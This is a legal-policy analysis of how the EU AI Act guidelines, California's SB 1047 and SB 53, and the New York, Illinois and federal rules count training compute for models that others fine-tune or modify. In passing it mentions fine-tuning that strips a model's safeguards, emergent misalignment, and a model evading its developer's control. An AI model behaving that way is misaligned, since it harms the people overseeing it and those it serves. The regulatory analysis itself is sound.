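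The guidelines keep the fixed figures only as a fallback for when the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute, for example because the developer hasn't disclosed it, and also can't estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model.

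Readers commonly mistake these figures for the rule itself. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, in *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, described the draft's threshold as a third of the computing power originally used to train the model, "roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs". That figure equals a third only if the original model took about 10^25 FLOP to train. The draft's wording, "a third of the training compute threshold for the original model", probably caused the confusion. *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, from the law firm Freshfields, states the final rule correctly, applying the fixed figures only to modifiers who neither know nor can estimate the original model's training compute.

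The mistake can make a company think it has become a provider when it hasn't, or miss that it has. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a modifier reaches one third at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens of full fine-tuning. If the modifier wrongly applied the fallback for ordinary models, it would think it became a provider after only 79 billion tokens. If instead the original model took 10^24 FLOP and the modification takes 5 × 10^23, a company that believed the threshold was always 3.3 × 10^24 would think it was well below it, even though it had used half of the original compute.

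For modifiers who can't find the original model's training compute, the fallback threshold is almost always stricter than a third of the actual figure. Models with systemic risk normally took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and other general-purpose models normally took more than 10^23, so the fallback, a third of 10^25 or 10^23, is normally lower. Modifiers therefore have good reason to estimate the original figure. This is usually easy for a model with public weights, since the number of parameters is known and the developer has often published the number of training tokens. The Commission doesn't say whether a modifier could rely on an outside researcher's estimate, but it accepts any method that the provider honestly judges accurate to within 30%.

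That tolerance is large for a comparison of two estimates. If the true modification compute is 30% above its estimate and the true original compute is 30% below its estimate, an estimated ratio of 18% means a true ratio of about one third.

### What one third means in training data

Full fine-tuning takes about 6PD operations for P parameters and D tokens. If the original developer also used 6PD, the modifier exceeds the line when

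6PD(new) > ⅓ × 6PD(original)

The sixes and the parameter counts cancel, leaving D(new) > ⅓D(original). To cross the threshold, the modifier must train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, whatever the model's size. One model in the Commission's annex was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need more than 6 trillion, the equivalent of tens of millions of books.

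Other methods use a different number of operations per token. If a method uses cP operations per token, the modification exceeds the one-third threshold when it processes more than 2/c times as many tokens as the original training run.

| Method | Operations per token used in training | Tokens needed, as a share of the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6P | More than 1/3 |
| Fine-tuning with a very small adapter | 4P | More than 1/2 |
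| Reinforcement learning that keeps every attempt | 8P | More than 1/4 |
| Private data from the same model, one sample in ten kept | 26P | More than 1/13 |

The last two rows use the cumulative definition of training compute, which applies to models with systemic risk. For models without systemic risk, the narrower definition could exclude the operations used to generate the attempts or the data, which would return both rows to one third.

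Because repeated passes count, a modifier with a small dataset could reach the one-third threshold by training on it many times, but the model would learn less from each additional pass. Most companies that fine-tune a model use far less compute than the threshold. Training the 70-billion-parameter model above on 1 billion tokens uses about 0.007% of its original compute, and reaching a third would take 5,000 times as much data.

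In most specialised fields there probably isn't enough good text to do that. Programming is an exception, because there are trillions of tokens of public code. Reinforcement learning is another, because the model generates its own training material, so the supply depends mainly on how much the developer is willing to spend.

### The original developer's own training

The rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the developer does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. This includes work by contractors on the developer's behalf and training after the model has gone on sale. A developer can use half of the original compute, or several times as much, on later training without creating a new model.

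The Commission explains that developers now build models iteratively, often distilling, compressing and merging versions, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another starts. Its draft had tried to separate them by treating a large enough modification by the original developer as a new model. The law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), confirms that the final threshold applies only to downstream actors.

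The developer must still keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. Any later training by the developer also adds to the model's cumulative compute. If the total reaches 10^25 FLOP after release, the developer must notify the Commission then.

It is unclear when further training becomes a large pre-training run of its own. The Commission distinguishes foundational training from fine-tuning for a specialised purpose, but a developer that continues pre-training on several trillion tokens is arguably doing some of both.

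Whether the one-third threshold applies also depends on who counts as the modifier. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the customer supplies the examples, but the training runs on the developer's computers and the developer usually keeps the resulting weights. The Commission says control of the weights may be important, which would suggest that the developer is the modifier. In that case, the training is part of the original model's lifecycle. If the customer is the modifier instead, the threshold applies, and the customer probably doesn't know how much compute trained the original model.

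This makes little practical difference to most customers. If a closed model with systemic risk uses 400 billion parameters for each token, a customer would have to do full fine-tuning on about 1.4 trillion tokens to become a provider, even under the strict fallback of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Modifications near or above one third

The original developers made the best-known large modifications from before the guidelines. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, then trained its largest version on another 1 trillion, mainly code, to make Code Llama 70B. The additional training was half the original amount. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by adding 5.5 trillion tokens of training, or about 31%, to models from a family trained on 18 trillion. An outside developer would have exceeded the one-third threshold by making Code Llama 70B and fallen just below it by making Qwen2.5-Coder. Neither ratio matters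 under the lifecycle rule, because each company modified its own model.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, appears to have exceeded the one-third threshold by a wide margin in 2026. It builds its own programming models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases, continued pre-training followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the first phase used a mix of data with an emphasis on code. Cursor found that models that predicted text better after this phase also did better after reinforcement learning.

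Cursor released the next version, Composer 2.5, on 18 May 2026 and said that 85% of the compute went into additional training. Handy AI's newsletter article *Model Drop* (2026) takes this to mean 85% of the model's total compute. If so, Moonshot's original training accounts for the other 15%, and Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as that, which is 17 times the one-third threshold.

The 85% figure comes from Cursor's product announcement and may not follow the Commission's definitions. Cursor may have measured chip time, which would give extra weight to reinforcement learning. But the real ratio would be as low as a third only if Cursor had overstated its compute relative to Moonshot's by a factor of 17. No plausible counting method makes that much difference, so if Handy AI's interpretation is right, Composer 2.5 is very probably above the one-third threshold.

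Composer 2.5 could also fall in the systemic-risk class, because its cumulative compute includes what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot's share is 15%, the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP as long as training Kimi K2.5 took more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which seems likely for a leading open model of early 2026.

Cursor might still argue that a model for writing code isn't general-purpose. The April draft would have helped, because its examples of models that could fall outside the definition included one trained only on code. Hacker and Holweg object to that example in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, because people write code for banks, hospitals and defence systems, so a coding model can affect many fields and create very different risks. The Commission left the example out of the final guidelines, where it treats code as a kind of text. Composer also started as a general model, which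 makes the argument even harder to make.

Control of the weights could also affect who counts as the modifier. In March 2026, Moonshot's Kimi account said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a training platform hosted by Fireworks AI, under a commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). If Fireworks held the weights during training, the Commission could ask whether Fireworks or Cursor was the modifier. Cursor seems the better answer, since it designed the training and sells the result. Moonshot would be the modifier only if Cursor had acted on its behalf, and nothing in the statement suggests that.

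### What a modifier has to do

A modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold has provider duties only if it places the modified model on the EU market. Offering the model there for download or through an API counts, as does building it into a product sold there. Purely internal use generally doesn't count, unless it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. The Act separately excludes exclusively military uses.

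For an ordinary general-purpose model, the duties are fairly light. The modifier must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data, and document its changes for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The EU AI Act's *Recital 109* (2024) limits a modifier's duties to the modification itself. A company that trained Llama on legal documents would have to describe those documents and what it did with them, but not how Meta trained the original. If it released the new weights under a free licence and met the Commission's other conditions for open-source models, it wouldn't need the technical documentation or the representative, but would still need the copyright policy and the data summary.

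The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, so the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it has reached or will reach the threshold. The modifier must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's April draft said explicitly that these duties cover the whole modified model and require a new risk assessment. The final version omits that sentence, but the only duties it limits to the modification are those for ordinary models. The full duties therefore still seem to apply. This makes sense, because nobody can test the safety of a modification separately from the model that contains it.

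The modifier can argue in its notification that the new model doesn't pose systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Fines for providers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Original developers may try to manage their own exposure by contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that they could restrict the fine-tuning a customer may do, or make the customer pay for any fine that results from it. The developer of an open model could lose the Act's open-source exemptions by restricting fine-tuning, because the exemptions require a licence that lets anyone modify the model freely.

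### Objections to the rule

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risks. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) makes this objection to compute thresholds for fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with too little compute for any reasonable threshold to catch. Hacker and Holweg add that even fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model behave badly in ways the developer didn't expect, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

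Capabilities can also change a great deal below the one-third threshold. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning greatly improved R1-Zero's mathematics scores, and even the highest estimate puts its compute at about a fifth of that used for pre-training. The one-third rule wouldn't have applied to DeepSeek because it was working on its own model, but an outsider could have done the same to an open model without reaching the threshold.

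The Commission replies that compute only indicates a significant change, and that it will look at individual cases. The legal test supports this answer, because it includes systemic risk and has no minimum amount of compute. But a company has no practical way of knowing when a modification that uses little compute would meet that test, and the Commission gives no example of one that does. In The Stack's article *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a spokesperson stressed the opposite concern, saying that businesses which make only a small modification "should not be unduly burdened".

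Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold but adding "consequence scanning", a structured check of what could go wrong. Their December 2025 article discusses the April draft, but they describe its threshold as a third of the original model's compute, which the Commission adopted in July, so their argument also applies to the final rule. They accept that a third may look too high, but think a high threshold is justifiable if a scan always accompanies it. A modifier that found major risks would become a provider however little compute it had used. Fine-tuning would normally pass the scan if it used ordinary industrial data, but not if it used hate speech.

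This would deal with some obvious cases that the one-third rule misses. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that turns a model with systemic risk into a hate bot. The original developer wouldn't be responsible for that work, and the modifier would have no systemic-risk duties if it weren't a provider. A scan should catch this, because the purpose of the training data is obvious. It seems less likely to catch emergent misalignment, which is unexpected by definition and which modifiers would usually have to test for. Companies that do their own scans also have an incentive not to find serious risks, since finding one gives them new duties.

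Requiring every modifier to test its model thoroughly would be more reliable, but Hacker and Holweg reject this because small companies often lack the means. The Commission gives the same reason for preferring criteria that are simple to check. This reasoning seems right for a small company that fine-tunes an ordinary model on its own documents, but it is harder to defend for models with systemic risk, where there are fewer original models and more could go wrong.

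A modifier could also avoid the rule by keeping its compute just below the threshold, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* warns. It would gain little from this with an ordinary model, since writing the documentation costs far less than the training, but it would gain more by avoiding the systemic-risk duties.

Several companies modifying a model in turn could together add much more compute without any of them crossing the one-third line. If three companies each use just under a third of the compute behind the version they received, the final model has had about 2.4 times the original compute. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an academic study, finds that the rules may create loopholes for fine-tuning along the value chain. The Commission doesn't explain whether "the original model" means the version each company started from or the first one in the chain.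 It also doesn't say whether repeated modifications by the same company are counted together, though it would be odd if they weren't.

This problem comes partly from a change the Commission made after the consultation. Under the April draft, a modifier that took an ordinary model's total above 10^25 FLOP could become the provider of a model with systemic risk, even if the modification was small. Hacker and Holweg approved, because this stopped companies from avoiding the duties by splitting development between them. The final guidelines don't include this rule. If an outsider adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the modification is only 17% of the original compute. The original developer would have to notify the Commission if it did the same training, but under the one-third criterion the outsider wouldn't.

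This gap exists for any original model that took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission could still find that the outsider had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but the draft's rule was clearer and would have been easy to keep.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission doesn't appear to have revised the guidelines. In April 2026 its published answers still gave the one-third figure and described the guidelines as not legally binding. The AI Office has also answered companies' questions about models that someone else has modified, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and may amend or withdraw them.

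The Commission appears to have made no public decision applying the rule to a modifier since it gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. That isn't surprising after a few months, especially as the Commission says it prefers to work informally with companies first. If it did fine a modifier, the company could ask the EU's courts to decide whether one third is a sound reading of the Act, since the Act doesn't mention that fraction.

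## California's rules on derivative models and cumulative compute, and the state laws that followed

California's legislature has tried two ways of dealing with modified models. SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning and left the original developer responsible for most models fine-tuned with less compute than that. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law a year later. It adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run, but it is unclear whether someone who modifies another company's model must count the compute that company used. New York and Illinois then copied much of SB 53's wording, and the same question arises under their laws.

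### How the line in SB 1047 moved

The final version of SB 1047 defined "covered models" as those that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. An early draft treated anything built on a covered model as a "derivative model" unless somebody had trained it entirely independently. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, explains that a company that published its weights could have become liable for a very different model that another company had trained on top of them, however much work that company had done.

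After the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, amendments added a threshold relative to the original model's training compute. A fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of that compute, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* also reports. Developers who let others fine-tune their models would have had to give them enough information to tell whether they had reached 25%, which in practice meant disclosing the original training compute or something close to it.

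By 18 June 2024, the version of the bill before an Assembly committee had replaced the relative threshold with a fixed one of 3 × 10^25 operations (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). In August the legislature added a minimum cost of $10 million. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* traces many of the August amendments to suggestions from the AI company Anthropic. It also lists a change that required a single developer to do all the fine-tuning that counted towards the threshold, so compute spent by several companies in turn wouldn't have been combined.

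| Version of SB 1047 | When a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative |
|---|---|
| Before the first Assembly amendments | Never, unless someone had trained it entirely independently |
| After those amendments | Fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute |
| Committee version, June 2024 | Fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final version, August 2024 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million |

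A fixed threshold is easier for a modifier to apply than a relative one, because the modifier needs to know only its own compute. The two thresholds are equal when the original model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, since a quarter of that is 3 × 10^25. For a model that took 10^27 operations, the relative threshold would have been 2.5 × 10^26, while the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 is only 3% of the original compute. As models grew, the fixed threshold would have made modifiers responsible after proportionally smaller changes.

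The dollar minimum had the opposite effect. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million to reach, so anyone who reached it would also have spent more than $10 million. Once prices had more than halved, a modifier would have needed more than 3 × 10^25 operations to spend $10 million. Mowshowitz expected prices to fall that far by January 2027. From that month, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from an annual inflation adjustment.

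### The four kinds of derivative

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), replaced "derivative model" with "covered model derivative" and listed four kinds:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million;
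- a copy combined with other software.

"Post-training modification" was broad enough to include giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into another product. A contractor that connected a covered model to a military database without changing its weights would therefore have created a derivative. Under laws that count only training operations, that connection would add no compute to the total.

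The third item seems to have a drafting mistake. Read literally, it covers only fine-tuning that costs *more* than $10 million, which excludes nearly all fine-tuning. A company that spent $5,000 training the safeguards out of a model would have created neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. The legislature probably meant to cover fine-tuning below $10 million, and Mowshowitz reads the bill as making the original developer responsible for all of it. The June version didn't have this gap because its third item had no dollar figure. The August amendments appear to have added the minimum cost to both definitions, when only the definition of a new covered model needed it.

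The mistake might not have mattered much. Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to plan tests for the risks of post-training modifications, which included fine-tuning regardless of its cost. The bill also applied to harm that the covered model itself "materially enabled", which could include harm done with a cheaply altered copy.

### Who answered for a small fine-tune

A modifier that met both parts of the threshold would have become the developer of a new covered model, with the full set of duties, including a written safety plan, tests, yearly audits and a means of shutting the model down. A modifier below the threshold would have had none of these duties. The bill would still have covered the derivative, but the original developer would have been responsible for taking reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical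 harm". This meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or AI conduct, or harm of similar gravity.

SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was high enough to leave the original developer responsible for almost all fine-tuning. For a model that uses 400 billion parameters for each token, that is enough compute for full fine-tuning on about 12.5 trillion tokens. The EU also sets a high threshold for modifiers, but the main practical difference is that a modification below the EU's threshold generally gives neither company new duties.

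Supporters of open models objected that a developer can't control what others do with weights it has published. According to Mowshowitz, some also argued that the bill would destroy open-source AI because nobody can shut down copies that strangers have downloaded. The bill's final text addressed the second objection by requiring a developer to be able to shut down only the models and derivatives that it controlled. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise assured the open-source community that downloaded models wouldn't contain "an immutable kill switch".

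The objection about responsibility was harder to answer. Mowshowitz replied that someone can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open model, so a rule that ended the developer's responsibility at the first fine-tune would leave the developer with none. He thought it fair for whoever did most of the work to bear the consequences. Under the final bill, developers would have been liable only for harm that their own conduct caused or materially enabled, and only if they had failed to take reasonable care.

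Giving the safety duties to the original developer seems reasonable for cheap and predictable changes. A developer that publishes a very capable model knows that people will try to remove its safeguards, and it can test how dangerous the model is without them. The case is weaker for changes just below the threshold. A modifier could have spent around $20 million on compute and used data that the original developer had never seen, and the bill would still have given the duties to the original developer. A lower threshold for modifiers would have been fairer to open developers, while still leaving them responsible for the removal of safeguards.

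### SB 53's single count

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and SB 53 was meant to carry out its recommendations. The same committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as much narrower than the vetoed one, relying mainly on transparency. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't set a standard of care. It has been in force since 1 January 2026.

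SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. In Counsel Stack's copy of the text, that total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and any "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The law has no category for derivative models and no separate compute threshold for fine-tuning.

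The duties fall on a "frontier developer", meaning someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" for it as the definition of a frontier model requires.

The two definitions are easy to apply together when a company works on its own models. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier developer. If an outsider does the same reinforcement learning, the law can be read in two ways. On the broad reading, the original operations count toward the outsider's total, so it is a frontier developer too. On the narrow reading, only its own 2 × 10^25 operations count, and SB 53 doesn't apply to it.

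### The case for counting the original developer's operations

Justin Curl, a Harvard law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, favours the broad reading, under which someone who fine-tunes an open model must count its pre-training compute. He writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025) that the statute "seems to say yes" on this question.

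Three details of the text support him. The count includes "the original training run" without limiting who carried it out. The text refers to "a preceding foundation model", though the legislature could have written "its own preceding foundation model". And the definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the rule about counting the original run.

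The definition of catastrophic risk also gives some support. One of its examples is a frontier model that evades the control of "its frontier developer or user", which suggests that every frontier model has a frontier developer. On the narrow reading, an outsider's modified version might have no frontier developer.

Curl sees two practical problems with the broad reading. Modifiers and regulators often can't find out how much compute went into the original model. That reading could also cover companies the legislature didn't have in mind. His example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models and might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service.

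The problem in this example arises only if the open model's training compute is above the threshold of 10^26 operations or just below it. If it is above, even the smallest material modification would be enough to cause the problem. The largest open model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family has 72 billion parameters, and the family's training data came to 18 trillion tokens. By the 6PD formula, that is about 7.8 × 10^24 operations, or a thirteenth of the threshold. Airbnb could fine-tune such a model every day without coming near 10^26.

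### The case for counting only the modifier's own

The newsletter article *More on SB 53*, published shortly before the legislature passed the bill, takes the opposite view. It argues that the law regulates a person who has trained a model and used the required computing power, "not someone else", so companies that customise another developer's model have no obligations under it. In a comment below the article, a reader quoted the sentence on what the compute count includes and asked why someone who fine-tunes a model wouldn't have to include the original training run.

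The strongest support for the narrow reading is the definition of a frontier developer, which includes the words "has used" and "intends to use". In ordinary English, a company that downloads a set of weights hasn't "used" the operations that produced them. The broad reading also makes these words nearly redundant. Every frontier model exceeds 10^26 operations by definition, so the legislature could have written "a person who has trained a frontier model". The need to cover training runs still in progress would explain "intends to use" but not "has used".

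The narrow reading can also explain why the sentence on counting compute mentions a preceding model. Large developers often build a new model from one of their own earlier ones. Without that sentence, they could argue that only the latest round of training counted.

Other parts of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), are less decisive. The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. One of its tasks is to keep "frontier developer" limited to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". This suggests the legislature didn't want to regulate companies such as a hotel chain with a customer-service bot. It may also suggest legislators feared the current wording would cover them.

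The department must also favour definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. The narrow reading meets both standards much better, because a company that modifies a model knows how much compute it uses itself.

On balance, the narrow reading better fits the definition of a frontier developer, which determines who has duties. But the argument is close enough that a careful company wouldn't rely on the narrow reading. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute. The Future of Privacy Forum also calls the count cumulative, but doesn't address whose compute it includes. None of these views binds a court, and the committee's analysis of SB 53 is little help because its summary of the definitions leaves out the sentence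 on later modifications.

Curl thinks the narrow reading would leave a serious gap, because companies such as Cursor could offer models near the frontier while avoiding the law. The gap is smaller for companies that add a great deal of compute. If Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total behind Composer 2.5, as its announcement seems to mean, the two readings would differ only if the total were between 10^26 and about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Above that, Cursor's own share would exceed the threshold. The gap mainly concerns small modifications of very large models, which is how most outsiders adapt them.

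Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in AI development. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. It would deal with his example but also exempt a defence contractor that mainly builds aircraft. He writes that the Department of Technology could make the change, but the final text of SB 53 only lets it recommend one. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but the legislature removed that power.

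### What the original developer still has to do

If the narrow reading is right, nobody may have to report on a model that an outsider has modified. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. *More on SB 53* warns that this wording could make the original developer responsible for other people's versions. It proposes a sentence to rule that out, but the legislature didn't add one.

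The sentence was probably unnecessary, because the duty arises when a developer *deploys* the modified version, meaning that it makes it available to others. An original developer doesn't deploy a model that someone else has altered and released. This is a large change from SB 1047, which gave the original developer duties towards derivatives it had never seen.

SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification, and catastrophic risk to include the risk that a developer's deployment will materially contribute to a disaster. A large developer that publishes its model's weights should therefore consider how others could modify the model when it assesses that risk. The law lets the developer decide how to do this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from the lawful activity of the federal government.

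### The revenue test

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million. Only large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report, and send the state regular summaries of risks from using their models internally.

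A smaller frontier developer has much lighter duties. Its transparency report needs only basic facts, such as the model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. So even under the broad reading, a start-up that fine-tunes a very large model would have to do little more than publish a short web page and report serious incidents.

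The broad reading is more of a problem for big companies outside the AI industry because the revenue test counts revenue from any business. *More on SB 53* cites a figure of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. If one of them fine-tuned a model that was already above 10^26 operations, the broad reading would give it the same duties as a leading AI lab. The article also objects that a model doesn't become safer because a small company trained it. That is true, but the test measures who can afford to comply, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that it might need further laws for smaller developers.

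### New York's distillation clause and its repeal

The first version of New York's RAISE Act addressed distillation, a kind of reuse that California's law leaves out. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models made by distilling one of these. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, distillation included training a smaller model on the larger one's output. A distilled model could therefore count as a frontier model even if its own training had used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

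The clause applied only if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million, which buys about 7 × 10^24 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices. Training a small student model can take less than 10^21 operations, which would cost a few hundred dollars. Even if running the teacher model cost much more, the total would be far below $5 million. The clause would have covered a company's distillation of a frontier model into another large one, but not the cheap distillations that are easiest to carry out.

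New York removed the clause in 2026, along with the $100 million condition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended definition follows California's almost word for word. The compute count now includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also adopted California's $500 million revenue test and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

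The amended law is clearer about fine-tuning but weaker on distillation. A student is a new model, so its training is hard to describe as a modification that someone "applies" to the teacher. Curl suggests that officials may have to count the teacher's compute to stop companies from using distillation to avoid SB 53, and he expects New York to face the same questions. He concedes that tracing the compute could be as difficult as it is for open models. If the teacher's compute were counted, even a tiny student of Llama 3.1 405B would start at about 40% of the threshold.

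These questions may be easier to settle in New York than in California. New York's RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If that power extends to the act's definitions, the office could specify whose computing operations a developer must count when it modifies a model. California would need a court ruling or an amendment for an equally binding answer.

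### The two sentences Illinois removed

Illinois came closest to explicitly addressing those who modify existing models. On 19 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a new version of SB 315, the state's frontier safety bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026). It used California's method of counting compute but added two sentences to the definition of a frontier developer.

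The first of these excluded the original developer "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version of that model". *More on SB 53* had called for this protection in California. The second included the modifier only "if that person meets the requirements of this definition" for the modified version.

The second sentence wouldn't have completely settled how to count, because whether a modifier meets the requirements still depends on whether its total includes the original run. But the word "if" favours the narrow reading. On the broad reading, nearly everyone who materially modified a frontier model would meet the requirements automatically, because the original run alone exceeds 10^26 operations. The condition makes much more sense if a modifier has to use that much compute itself.

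Two days later Edly-Allen filed another *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which deleted both sentences. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill that incorporates the Senate's amendments, omits them but keeps California's phrase about modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* uses the same terms to describe how the enacted law counts compute.

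The deletion could mean that legislators rejected the rule, thought it unnecessary, or wanted to match the other states, so it is weak evidence for either reading. The engrossed bill's definition of a frontier developer may slightly favour the broad reading, however. California's definition refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", while Illinois's refers to someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". The Illinois wording still suggests the trainer's own computing power, but less explicitly.

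Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template, with independent audits as the main addition. Large frontier developers must be audited every year from 2028. A bank or retailer that counted as a large frontier developer only because it had fine-tuned someone else's model would therefore pay much more to comply in Illinois than in California.

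The engrossed bill also defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. SB 1047 had the same limit. A defence ministry that fine-tuned a model itself would therefore not be a frontier developer on either reading, but a private contractor doing the same work for it could be.

### Federal challenges to the state laws

The Trump administration wants a single federal approach to AI instead of separate state laws. A Mondaq article on New York's RAISE Act sets out arguments that federal agencies might use against such laws in court. One is that requiring companies to publish safety frameworks compels speech, contrary to the First Amendment. Another relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how much a state can burden interstate trade. Developers normally train one model for the whole country, so New York's rules could in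 effect determine how they manage that model everywhere.

Both arguments concern the duties and don't depend on how a state counts compute. But the broad reading would make a Commerce Clause challenge easier to illustrate, because it would extend a state's rules to companies that had done only a little fine-tuning elsewhere.

A federal definition could also change how compute is counted without invalidating any state law. When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must follow federal definitions as far as they are consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress set a compute threshold and specified whose operations count towards it, the department would have to consider that in its next annual review, though the legislature would still have to make the change.

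## United States federal reporting and export rules

Between 2023 and early 2025, the Biden administration wrote rules on training compute for AI developers, cloud companies and exporters of model weights. The export rule covered fine-tuning in more detail than any other American instrument. None of these rules now applies, and no federal rule in force in late 2026 appears to count the compute used to modify a model.

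### Reports from developers

Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons (reproduced in Federal Register, 2024). The definition also included models that someone could easily modify to perform well at such tasks. A developer could therefore have to report on a model because of what it might be able to do after fine-tuning.

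The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Epoch AI reads the order as counting post-training as well as pre-training. Under that reading, a developer whose post-training took its own model from 9.5 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26 operations would have had to report it. It is less clear whether an outsider who fine-tuned a model of that size was "developing" it.

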